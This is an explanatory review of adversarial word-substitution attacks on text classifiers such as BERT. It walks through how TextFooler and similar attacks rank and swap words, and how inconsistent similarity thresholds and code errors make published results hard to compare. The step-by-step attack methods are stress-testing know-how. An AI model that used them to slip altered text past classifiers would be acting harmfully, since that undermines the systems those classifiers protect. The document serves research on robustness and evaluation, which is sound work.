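# Inconsistent settings and reproducibility in research on adversarial attacks against text classifiers

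## How text attacks are built and scored

A text classifier is a model that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, or news stories by topic. An adversarial attack alters a text slightly so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category, while a human reader would still put it in the right one. Researchers run such attacks mostly to test how robust a classifier is, and they call the classifier under attack the victim model.

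The most common text attack is word substitution, which replaces words, usually with near-synonyms, until the victim model's prediction changes. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example. The victim model classified a scathing film review as negative with 78% confidence. The attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters", and the model then classified the review as positive with 59.8% confidence.

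Researchers in this field report results as percentages, either how often an attack succeeds or how accurate the model remains under attack. They set up their attacks so differently that these percentages often cannot be compared across papers.

### What counts as a small change

Adversarial attacks came to text from image recognition. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can shift every pixel by a tiny amount without a viewer noticing. Researchers set a maximum shift, usually written ε, and count how many images an attack can make a classifier mislabel within that limit. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes comparison problems in image research too, but anyone can at least compute the size of a change to an image.

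The numerical limit on changes to an image, ε, has no direct equivalent for text. Readers can see every word replacement, and a single one can reverse a text's meaning. An attacker also can't change a word by a small amount. Models represent words as vectors (lists of numbers), but a slightly altered vector usually doesn't match any word. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) first applies the image definition to text by adding up the differences between old and new words and requiring the total to stay below ε. These differences are undefined until words are assigned numerical values, and the paper's method instead requires correct spelling, correct grammar and little change in meaning.

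The number of words changed also doesn't show whether an attack has preserved a text's meaning, grammar and natural style. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes only one word but alters the meaning. Replacing "compare" with "compares" also changes one word, and it keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" preserves both meaning and grammar, but a reader would suspect tampering.

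They therefore define an adversarial text as one that fools the model and satisfies a set of constraints, which are rules about what changes are permitted. Many constraints include a numerical threshold, such as a minimum similarity score. Which constraints make sense depends on the task. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, whereas readers of a pirated document may not care about alterations. Even the requirement to keep the meaning is only a proxy for keeping the correct label. If the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

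### One review, step by step

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates TextFooler, an attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), with the five-word review "Perfect performance by the actor". The victim model is BERT, a pre-trained language model, further trained as a sentiment classifier. It rates the review positive at 99%.

The attack begins with a word importance ranking, which orders the words by their estimated effect on the victim model to decide which to replace first. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, queries the victim model with the remaining text, and records how far the score for the correct label falls. Suppose the positive score drops from 0.99 to 0.55 without "perfect", to 0.95 without "performance" and to 0.97 without "actor". The importance scores are then 0.44, 0.04 and 0.02. If deleting a word flips the label, TextFooler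 also adds the rise in the other label's score, which moves that word up the list. It removes "by" and "the" from the list as stop words, since replacing them tends to break the grammar. The ranking takes six queries, one for the full review and one for each deletion.

TextFooler starts with "perfect" and looks up as many as 50 words whose vectors lie closest to it. Ordinary word vectors place words that occur in similar contexts close together, including opposites such as "fast" and "slow", so TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, which researchers have adjusted to bring synonyms together and move antonyms apart. If the list holds "flawless", "spotless", "perfectly" and "ideal", a part-of-speech check removes "perfectly" because it is an adverb. TextFooler then uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole text into a vector, to score each altered review by the angle between its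 vector and the original's. It discards any candidate that scores below the threshold.

TextFooler queries the victim model with every version that remains. In the published example, the attack stopped after replacing "perfect" with "spotless", because BERT rated "Spotless performance by the actor" negative at 100%. If several versions had flipped the label, TextFooler would have kept the one most similar to the original review. If none had, it would have kept the one that lowered the positive score most and moved on to "performance". An unfavourable review in the TextFooler paper needed three replacements, with "contrived situations" becoming "engineered circumstances" and "totally" becoming "fully". The attack fails on a text if the list of words runs out before the label flips.

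### Scores or labels only

Nearly every step above uses the victim model's confidence score. The attacker knows nothing about the model's inner workings but can see that deleting "perfect" lowered the score by 44 points. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) calls this the soft-label black-box setting. An attacker with full access to the model could skip much of the probing and use the model's gradients to find which words matter.

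Many deployed systems return only a label. The ranking step then fails, because deleting one word seldom changes the label and most words would score zero. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes an attack that instead starts by replacing randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label changes. It stops if it has replaced 30% of the words without changing the label. A text altered this way usually differs from the original more than it needs to, so the attack restores original words one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong. It then searches for synonyms that bring the remaining altered positions closer to the original, checking each time that the model still misclassifies the text. *PivotAttack* (2026) and *LBA* (2026), two more recent papers on label-only attacks, compare methods under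 a fixed query budget, which is the maximum number of times an attack may call the victim model for one text.

A success rate obtained from labels alone and one obtained with scores therefore answer different questions, even where everything else matches.

### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack, a Python toolkit by Morris and colleagues, builds every attack from a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. Much of the later literature has adopted this decomposition.

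The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. For the review above, the goal is untargeted because any label other than "positive" counts as success. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. With two classes the two goals are the same, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, but with three or more the targeted goal is harder.

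The transformation proposes changes, and it does so without regard to whether they are any good: in the example it is the lookup of nearby word vectors. Constraints then throw proposals out. Together the two fix the search space, meaning all altered texts that the allowed replacements and the constraints permit. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give its size before any constraint applies. A text with $W$ replaceable words and $T$ substitutes for each has

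$$(T+1)^W - 1$$

altered versions. The three content words of the sample review, with 50 substitutes each, already allow 132,650. Twenty such words allow about $10^{34}$.

No attack can try every text in the search space, so each uses a search method, a procedure for finding one that fools the victim model. TextFooler uses a greedy search, which decides on one word at a time, in order of importance, and never revisits a decision. Other methods work on several partly altered texts at once, which requires more queries.

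The toolkit's first release packaged 16 published attacks as attack recipes, each with all its settings fixed. The toolkit's components remain in use. For example, *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) applies them to benchmark questions for large language models.

### Five attacks that recur

The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of altered copies of a text. In each of at most 20 rounds, it favours the copies closest to the target label, combines their replacements, and alters the resulting copies again.

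PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), an attack by Ren and colleagues, replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and names with other names of the same type. It ranks words by combining how much the victim model depends on each word with how much the best available synonym would lower the correct label's score.

TextFooler is the greedy attack of the worked example, and later papers use it as a standard baseline.

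BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one copy of BERT to propose replacement words that could fool another. It leaves the original word in place while BERT makes its predictions, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well.

BAE, from Garg and Ramakrishnan, hides a word and has BERT fill the gap. It can also insert new words beside existing ones. BERT may well replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good", so BAE depends on a similarity filter to remove such proposals.

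| Attack | Source of replacements | Main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 8 nearest counter-fitted vectors | Word distance, language-model filter, cap on words changed | Genetic algorithm |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms, similar names | None beyond the synonym list and name type | Greedy, by saliency and score drop |
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted vectors | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence encoder | Greedy, by deletion |
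| BERT-Attack | BERT predictions, word visible | Cap on words changed, sentence encoder, antonym filter for sentiment | Greedy, by masking |
| BAE (replacement) | BERT predictions, word hidden | Part of speech, sentence encoder | Greedy, by deletion |

The outputs differ as a result. Garg and Ramakrishnan ran two of these attacks on the review "This film offers many delights and surprises". The replacement version of BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", while TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", which is barely intelligible. Both changed the classifier's label, so they count equally as successes.

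### Same test set, different experiment

The main measures are commonly the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors, and the accuracy under attack, which is the share of all test texts that the victim model still classifies correctly afterwards. Most papers also report the share of words changed, a similarity score and the number of queries. For instance, Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on MR, a collection of single-sentence film reviews, from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing 16.7% of the words and using 166 queries per text on average.

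The same paper compares TextFooler with the genetic attack on SNLI, a dataset where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its table gives success rates of 95.8% for TextFooler and 70.0% for the genetic attack, but the two attacks differ in all four parts. The genetic attack succeeded only if it changed "follows" to "contradicts" or the reverse, while any wrong label counted as a success for TextFooler. The genetic attack chose among 8 neighbours of a word, and TextFooler among 50. The genetic attack used a language-model filter and a limit on the share of words changed, while TextFooler used a part-of-speech check and a sentence encoder. Their search methods also differed. The victim models seem to differ too. The table names InferSent, a sentence-encoding model, but the 70% is the figure that Alzantot and colleagues had published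 for a simpler network that adds up word vectors.

To compare the search methods alone, Morris and colleagues re-evaluated TextFooler's greedy search and the genetic search it had originally outperformed, running both against BERT on the MR reviews under TextFooler's own constraints. This time the genetic search did better, succeeding on 95.0% of texts against 91.1% for the greedy search, though it needed about forty times as many queries. Morris and colleagues attribute TextFooler's original advantage to more lenient constraints.

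The same attack can also produce different results in different papers. In the BAE paper, Garg and Ramakrishnan ran TextFooler against BERT on MR, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 30.7%. The original TextFooler paper started from nearly the same accuracy but reported a drop to 11.5%. A stricter similarity threshold in the BAE paper might explain much of the gap, but the two figures alone are not enough to confirm this. The difference changes how the attacks rank, because BAE's strongest version left BERT with 19.2% accuracy, which makes it stronger than TextFooler by the BAE paper's figure and weaker by the TextFooler paper's.

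Recent work still compares attacks that run under different constraints. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a new genetic attack that in its best case cut a model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%. The genetic attack changed nearly twice as many words as BAE and, unlike BAE, has no part-of-speech or similarity constraint. The two attacks also draw their replacement words from different sources. It is therefore unclear how much of the 22-point difference comes from the genetic search.

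## Setting the similarity and grammar constraints

Most constraints on a word-substitution attack depend on a manually chosen threshold, such as a minimum similarity of 0.7 between the old word and the new one. Zhan, Yang and colleagues complain in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* (2024) that papers often adopt such thresholds without justifying them. In at least two well-known attacks, the threshold also means something different in the code from what a reader of the paper would assume.

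### What each constraint measures and what it misses

The cheapest check compares the replacement with the word it replaces. If $u$ and $v$ are the two word vectors, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine of two word vectors equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The constraint accepts a replacement if the cosine reaches a threshold. Attacks usually also keep only a fixed number of nearest words, and either limit may be the stricter one for a given word. When Zhan and colleagues raised this number from 10 to 50 in attacks on a news classifier, the success rate rose by 19% and the number of queries by 121%.

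Word vectors don't account for the sentence a word appears in. Jin and colleagues give the example "One man shows the ransom money to the other", in which TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify". The two words are close in one sense of "show", but not in this one. Even counter-fitted vectors allow some opposites as replacements. A GitHub user found a review among TextFooler's published outputs that called a director's portrayal of modern women "just unthinkable". The attack had changed this to "just imaginable" and counted it as a success. A replacement that would be harmless in a film review can also change the correct answer in another task. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat who is running, but "a girl is running" doesn't.

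The sentence-encoder check should catch some of these errors because it also covers the surrounding words. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE all use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a general-purpose model from Google. Morris and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.782 between USE's scores and human ratings on a standard set of sentence pairs, against 0.865 for a version of BERT trained for the purpose. USE therefore misses a fair number of the changes in meaning that people notice. For "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler without the sentence check replaced "expressive" with "diction". With the check, the replacement was "affective", which is better but still wrong.

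Grammar needs its own constraints. The usual one, a part-of-speech filter, doesn't check number or tense, so "compare" can become "compares" after "can't". It can also fail on words that can be two parts of speech. Jin and colleagues report an example in which "biking" was replaced to give "A man with headphones is motorcycle". TextAttack's version of TextFooler also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, the part-of-speech filter made altered texts more predictable to a language model but increased their grammatical errors. In most cases, the filter also led attacks to change slightly more words, which may explain the added errors.

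Most attacks also do not replace stop words. TextFooler's stop word list includes "not", "no" and "never", so the attack cannot reverse a sentence's meaning simply by replacing one of these words. Zhan and colleagues found that protecting stop words generally lowered attack success but improved most measures of text quality. They tried three standard lists, and the choice made little difference.

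A grammar checker is stricter. LanguageTool, an open-source proofreader, combines thousands of hand-written rules with statistics on unusual word sequences. An attack can use it to reject any change that adds an error, but none of the five attacks described earlier uses a grammar checker. When Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool on the attacks' outputs, half of TextFooler's altered texts had more errors than the originals, despite the part-of-speech filter. Across 3,115 outputs of TextFooler and the genetic attack, one rule, on verb forms after words such as "can't", flagged 25 errors in the original texts and 328 in the altered ones.

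Grammar checkers also miss some problems. For example, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which breaks no grammar rule. The MR film reviews come lowercased and tokenized, and a rule-based checker has difficulty parsing some of them.

The last common constraint caps the share of words an attack may change. If $m$ of a text's $n$ words change, then $m/n$ must be at most some limit $\rho$. Every word counts equally, so "unthinkable" was only one word in thirteen. The number of changes allowed also grows with the text's length. A 40% cap allows 3 changes in an 8-word sentence and 86 in a 215-word review.

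A cap nevertheless shrinks the search space enormously. With $W$ replaceable words, $T$ substitutes for each and at most $k$ changes, the number of altered texts is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\binom{W}{i}T^i$$

For twenty replaceable words with 50 substitutes each, the uncapped total was about $10^{34}$. If those are all the words in the text, a 40% cap leaves about $5\times10^{18}$ altered texts and a 10% cap leaves 476,000. Stricter word similarity instead reduces $T$, the number of substitutes per word. If $T$ fell to 5, the uncapped total would be about $4\times10^{15}$.

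### The settings of the five attacks

The table lists the published settings beside those in TextAttack's recipes, which many later papers use. The genetic attack's word threshold is the value Morris and colleagues report.

| Attack and version | Minimum word cosine | Minimum sentence similarity | Compared with | Text encoded | Cap on words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 0.75 | None | – | – | Yes |
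| PWWS | None | None | – | – | No |
| TextFooler, paper | 0.7 | No value given | Original in the text, previous step in the algorithm | Whole text | No |
| TextFooler, TextAttack | 0.5 | 0.841, angular | Previous step | 15-word window | No |
| BERT-Attack, its authors | None | 0.4–0.7 on IMDB, 0–0.2 on MultiNLI | Original | Whole text | 40% for most datasets |
| BERT-Attack, TextAttack | None | 0.2, cosine | Original | Whole text | 40% |
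| BAE, its authors | None | 0.8 | Previous step | 15-word window | No |
| BAE, TextAttack | None | 0.936, cosine | Original | 15-word window | No |

TextFooler's word similarity threshold differs between the paper and the code. Jin and colleagues report setting it to 0.7 to balance variety against similarity, but TextAttack's developers note in a comment that the released code and some empirical results suggest 0.5. A cosine of 0.7 permits an angle of up to 45.6° between two word vectors, and 0.5 permits 60°. TextFooler keeps at most 50 candidates per word, so the difference has no effect on a word with at least 50 neighbours above 0.7. For a word with fewer, the lower threshold admits less similar candidates. The published results presumably come from the released code, so someone who rebuilds TextFooler from the paper would get a somewhat weaker attack.

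Information about BERT-Attack's settings comes largely from emails. Li and colleagues told TextAttack's developers that they had applied the sentence-similarity threshold only after generating all the altered texts. They used thresholds of 0.4 to 0.7 for IMDB (long film reviews) and 0 to 0.2 for MultiNLI (short sentence pairs). TextAttack's recipe uses 0.2 for every dataset and applies it during the search.

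The same similarity threshold tends to give a lower success rate when it is applied after the attack rather than during it. An attack that checks similarity as it runs can reject a replacement word and try another. If the check comes only at the end, a text that falls below the threshold counts as a failure, even though a different replacement might have passed.

### TextFooler's missing π

Sentence thresholds are harder to read than word thresholds because attacks use more than one formula for similarity. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between two text vectors. Some attacks use $c$ itself. Others use angular similarity, which converts the cosine back into an angle and rescales it:

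$$s=1-\frac{\arccos(c)}{\pi}$$

Here $\arccos(c)$ is the angle in radians. Dividing by $\pi$ makes the score range from 0 for opposite vectors to 1 for vectors that point the same way.

TextFooler's original code leaves out the division, according to the comments in TextAttack's recipe, and computes $1-\arccos(c)$. The nominal threshold is 0.5, a value that doesn't appear in the paper. In the original code, a text passes if

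$$1-\arccos(c)\ge 0.5,\quad\text{so}\quad \arccos(c)\le 0.5\ \text{radians}=28.6^\circ$$

The lowest permitted cosine is therefore $\cos(0.5)=0.878$. With the division by $\pi$, the same 0.5 would allow an angle of $\pi/2$, or 90°, and a cosine of 0. That would be almost no constraint, since vectors at right angles have nothing in common. To reproduce the original behaviour with the correct formula, TextAttack raises the threshold to

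$$1-\frac{0.5}{\pi}=0.8408$$

The omission made TextFooler stricter than its nominal threshold of 0.5. A researcher who implements angular similarity correctly and copies that threshold will allow an angle more than three times as large. The resulting attack will probably have a higher success rate than TextFooler's, and the improvement will come entirely from the looser constraint.

The formula $1-\arccos(c)$ seems to have been copied from USE's official code, which was the source given when a GitHub user asked about it. An older USE example on notebook.community does compute the score without $\pi$, while the current example from TensorFlow divides the angle by $\pi$. The omission was harmless in the older example because it measures how well similarity scores correlate with human ratings, and rescaling every angle by the same factor leaves a correlation unchanged. However, omitting $\pi$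 does change which texts pass a fixed threshold.

### BAE's 0.8

TextAttack's recipe for BAE quotes the BAE paper as setting a threshold of 0.8 for cosine similarity. Read literally, this permits an angle of 36.9°. But BAE's code builds on TextFooler's, so TextAttack's developers conclude that it has the same missing $\pi$. In that case a text passes only if the angle is at most 0.2 radians, which is 11.5°, and the cosine is at least 0.980. The equivalent angular threshold is

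$$1-\frac{0.2}{\pi}=0.9363$$

The recipe applies a threshold of 0.9363 to cosine similarity. This looks like a mistake, because 0.9363 is the converted value for angular similarity. As a cosine threshold, it allows angles of up to 20.6°, nearly twice the limit in the original code.

| How the threshold applies | TextFooler, nominal 0.5 | BAE, nominal 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As a plain cosine | 60.0°, cosine 0.500 | 36.9°, cosine 0.800 |
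| As angular similarity | 90.0°, cosine 0.000 | 36.0°, cosine 0.809 |
| In the original code, without π | 28.6°, cosine 0.878 | 11.5°, cosine 0.980 |
| In TextAttack's recipe | 28.6°, cosine 0.878 | 20.6°, cosine 0.936 |

Plain cosine similarity and angular similarity nearly agree at a threshold of 0.8, which is TextAttack's default for USE, so a user who confuses the two formulas there would hardly notice. They diverge at thresholds further from 0.8, where cosine similarity is much stricter at 0.5 and angular similarity is stricter near 1.

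In the original code, BAE's setting was also much stricter than TextFooler's, which is hard to see from their nominal thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5. BAE permitted an angle of up to 11.5°, compared with 28.6° for TextFooler. BAE's effective cosine threshold of 0.980 is almost exactly the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues chose for a tightened TextFooler after testing altered texts on people, although BAE applied it differently.

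### Which earlier text to compare with

An attack that changes several words can compare each new version with the original text or with the version just before the latest change. Jin and colleagues describe the first method in the body of their paper, but their algorithm listing uses the second, as does TextAttack's TextFooler recipe.

If each new version of a text is compared only with the previous one, the text can drift away from the original. If the encoder reads the whole text and each change may turn its vector by up to 28.6°, the vector could be as much as 85.9° from the original after three changes, even though every step passed. Real drift is usually smaller because successive changes don't all push the vector in the same direction. Three changes is a realistic number, since TextFooler changed about that many words in an MR review of average length. Comparing each version with the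 original would limit the total to 28.6°, however many words changed.

Drift also makes the search space harder to define. If an attack compares each altered text with the previous step instead of the original, whether a text is permitted can depend on which word the attack changes first. Two search methods with identical stated constraints can therefore differ in which texts they are able to reach.

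TextAttack's developers quote an email in which the BAE team confirms that it compared with the previous step and suggests comparing with the original text instead. The recipe follows this suggestion, which makes it stricter than the original BAE about the reference text. It is also looser about the angle, so its success rate could be higher or lower than the published one.

### The whole text or a window

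The encoder can process the whole text or only a window around the changed word, and TextAttack's *Sentence Encoder Class* supports both. With a 15-word window, it takes the same stretch from the reference text and the altered text, encodes each, and compares the two vectors.

A simplified encoder shows why this matters. Suppose a text's vector is the average of its word vectors, and all the words are unrelated, so that their vectors are at right angles and equally long. If $m$ of $n$ words change to new unrelated words, the cosine between the old and new text vectors is

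$$\frac{n-m}{n}$$

If an encoder simply averaged word vectors, replacing one word in a 15-word window with an unrelated one would give a cosine of 0.933, which passes TextFooler's effective minimum of 0.878 but fails BAE's 0.980. If the attack encoded a whole 215-word review, the average length in IMDB, the same replacement would give 0.995 and pass both. The attack could replace 26 words with unrelated ones before the cosine fell below 0.878. At BERT-Attack's minimum of 0.2, it could replace 172, so the 40% cap on replaced words would stop it long before the sentence constraint did. Real encoders don't simply average words, and real replacements are usually related to the originals, so the exact figures won't carry over, but a bad replacement should still lower the similarity less in a longer text.

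A window shrinks the search space for long texts, but changes outside it don't affect the similarity score, even if the attack compares the text with the original.

TextAttack's recipes for TextFooler and BAE skip the sentence check if a text has fewer words than the window. The BAE paper reports lowering the threshold to 0.1 for such inputs, which accepts nearly every change. In TextAttack's version of TextFooler, the sentence check would not run on the five-word review "Perfect performance by the actor" or on the thirteen-word review in which "unthinkable" became "imaginable".

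This exemption may explain a puzzling result in the TextFooler paper. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence similarity constraint and attacked BERT again, accuracy under attack on MR fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, as one would expect from a larger search space. On SNLI it fell only from 4.0% to 3.6%. They suggest that USE is less sensitive to changes in texts of under 20 tokens. But SNLI texts average 8 words, and BAE presents its lower threshold for short texts as kept from TextFooler, so the constraint may hardly have applied to SNLI.

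Two other figures fit that explanation. TextFooler's altered SNLI texts averaged a similarity of only 0.45 to the originals, below the nominal threshold of 0.5. When Morris and colleagues removed the sentence constraint from their tightened TextFooler, the success rate on SNLI rose from 7.2% to 31.2%. A strict enough sentence constraint can evidently restrict attacks on short texts, though their threshold was also much higher.

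### How far the constraints move the results

Morris and colleagues removed the tightened TextFooler's three constraints one at a time, which gives a rough idea of which matter most. The constraints were a word threshold of 0.9, a sentence threshold of 0.98 and a grammar check. On IMDB, the attack succeeded on 13.9% of texts with all three in place, 15.0% without the grammar check, 45.0% without the sentence constraint and 87.1% without the word threshold. The order was the same on the other four datasets. The grammar check might matter more in an attack with a looser word threshold, because a cosine threshold of 0.9 probably already excludes many ungrammatical replacements.

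Zhan and colleagues instead kept each attack's search method and gave it new search spaces. Their strict space takes up to 20 replacements per word from HowNet, a database of word meanings. It leaves stop words unchanged and requires a similarity of at least 0.95 on BERTScore, a measure that compares texts using BERT's word vectors. Their loose space takes 20 suggestions per word from RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and has no constraints. They attacked BERT on AG News, a dataset of news stories in four topics, using 500 texts in each of two runs.

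| Attack | Success rate in the strict space | With its own settings | In the loose space |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 8.3% | 50.6% | 85.2% |
| BAE | 9.7% | 17.9% | 81.6% |
| PWWS | 20.8% | 46.5% | 82.1% |

TextFooler's success rate is 33 points higher than BAE's when each attack uses its own settings. Both use the same greedy search, and the gap almost disappears when they also share a search space. BAE is slightly ahead in the strict space and slightly behind in the loose one. PWWS trails TextFooler when each uses its own settings, but its success rate in the strict space is more than twice TextFooler's.

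TextFooler added about 1.2 grammatical errors per text with its own settings, but in the loose space its altered texts had slightly fewer errors than the originals. RoBERTa generates words that fit the surrounding sentence, so they tend to be grammatical even without a part-of-speech filter. However, they may not mean the same thing as the words they replace, and average similarity to the original text fell from 0.87 to 0.81.

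## Checking whether attacked texts keep their meaning

Attack papers usually claim that a person would read the altered text the same way as the original. Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the category a human would choose. Alzantot and colleagues report that people classified the genetic attack's texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Few people took part in the checks behind these claims. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) count two raters for the TextFooler paper, three each for the BAE and BERT-Attack papers, six for the PWWS paper and twenty for the genetic attack's paper.

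Researchers can afford to have people rate a sample of attacked texts. Morris and colleagues paid 6 cents per answer and collected ten answers on each of 100 texts, which comes to $60 for each pairing of an attack with a dataset. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives the usual reason for relying on automatic measures instead, which is that human rating is inefficient and expensive. People can't rate every candidate during a search that takes thousands of queries, but researchers can set the thresholds from people's ratings of a sample of finished texts.

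### From ratings to thresholds

Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds: meaning, grammar, overlap and non-suspicion. Overlap constraints limit how far the characters of the new text differ from the original, and non-suspicion constraints require that readers not notice any tampering. A program can compute overlap exactly, so the human and grammar checks covered the other three. The team reran TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, MR and Yelp (business reviews), and the genetic attack against an LSTM (an older type of neural network) on IMDB.

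Crowdworkers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An attack needed an average of 4 ("agree") to pass. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

The wording of the question affects the answers. Morris and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site that offers a ready-made form asking how similar two sentences are. They warn that this form favours attacks, because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. Earlier studies had often asked about similarity.

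Raters also disagreed with each other. On average, 5.09 of the ten workers chose the most popular of the five answers, compared with about 3.8 if all ten had answered at random. Two or three raters are therefore a weak basis for claiming that an attack preserves meaning.

To test suspicion, workers were shown a shuffled mix of original and altered MR reviews and asked which ones a computer had changed. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They identified 57% of TextFooler's texts and wrongly flagged 18.6% of the originals.

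LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found more errors than in the original in 32% of the genetic attack's texts and half of TextFooler's. The paper's abstract gives a different figure, 38%, which matches the average of TextFooler's rates on five datasets.

Morris and colleagues then chose stricter thresholds in two stages. They first showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity, compared the average answers, and chose a minimum similarity of 0.9. Keeping that minimum, they ran the attack at five sentence similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 texts from each. At 0.98, workers on average agreed that the altered texts kept their meaning.

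The 0.98 threshold applies to a version of BERT trained to compare sentences, so a researcher can't copy it directly into an attack that uses USE. For the same reason, BAE's effective threshold of 0.980 isn't necessarily as strict.

### What the stricter thresholds did

The tightened TextFooler combines these thresholds and a LanguageTool check with the original search method. The table compares it with the original on BERT.

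| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, original | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, tightened | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Fall in percentage points | 71.1 | 87.9 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 80.3 |
| Meaning rating, original | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, tightened | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Texts with added grammar errors, original | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% | 26.7% | 20.1% |
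| Texts with added grammar errors, tightened | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Success fell by at least 71 points on every dataset. The altered texts also became harder to spot, with workers guessing correctly 58.8% of the time. On ten randomly chosen MR reviews, the original attack succeeded nine times and the tightened one once. That one success was on a review that praised a film for "some clever bits". The tightened attack changed "bits" to "traits", while the original had changed it to "smithereens".

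The Yelp texts still averaged slightly below the pass mark, and nobody rated the SNLI and MultiNLI texts. The paper also gives two success rates for the original TextFooler on MR texts, 86.6% here and 91.1% in its comparison of search methods, without explaining the difference. The attack and the model appear to be the same in both cases.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) objects to choosing a threshold from average ratings. Suppose half the replacements with a cosine of 0.8 earn a rating of 5 and half earn a 2. The average of 3.5 is too low, so the threshold removes the good half along with the bad. The paper's raters approved some replacements with a cosine well below 0.9. A threshold can also keep bad texts, since a group can average 4.06 while many of its texts score below 4. The success rates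 under the tightened thresholds therefore don't equal the share of texts on which BERT has a genuine weakness.

Hauser and colleagues reran TextFooler at several milder settings. They compared each altered text with the original instead of with the text from the previous step, and measured sentence similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE).

| Minimum word cosine | Minimum sentence cosine | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
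|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

TextFooler succeeded on 85.0% of AG News texts and 90.5% of Yelp texts when its sentence constraint compared each changed text with the previous step, as it usually does, so the constraint made almost no difference. Comparing with the original text instead, at the same threshold, cut success by 60 percentage points on AG News and 41 on Yelp. Much of TextFooler's reported success therefore comes from letting small changes add up over successive steps.

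### Rating one replacement at a time

Hauser and colleagues also had people judge single replacements from four attacks on BERT. For each attack, they collected 100 word pairs and another 100 replacements within 11-word excerpts. Ten workers rated each item from 1 to 7 by how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. A replacement passed if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

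In a trial run, many workers accepted "good" and "bad" as interchangeable, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues added a note explaining that the question was about meaning and rejected workers who gave strange answers to control pairs such as "sofa" and "couch".

In context, 24% of TextFooler's replacements passed, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. BAE had the strictest sentence threshold of the four, so a high USE score doesn't guarantee that a text keeps its meaning.

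Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an altered text as valid only if every replacement passes. If $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that changed $i$ words and $q$ is the share of replacements that pass, the share of valid attacks is approximately

$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so a text with one change has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has 5.8%, and a text with three has 1.4%. Over all its successful attacks, the estimated share of valid texts is about 4%. The share is slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. They base their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning on these estimates.

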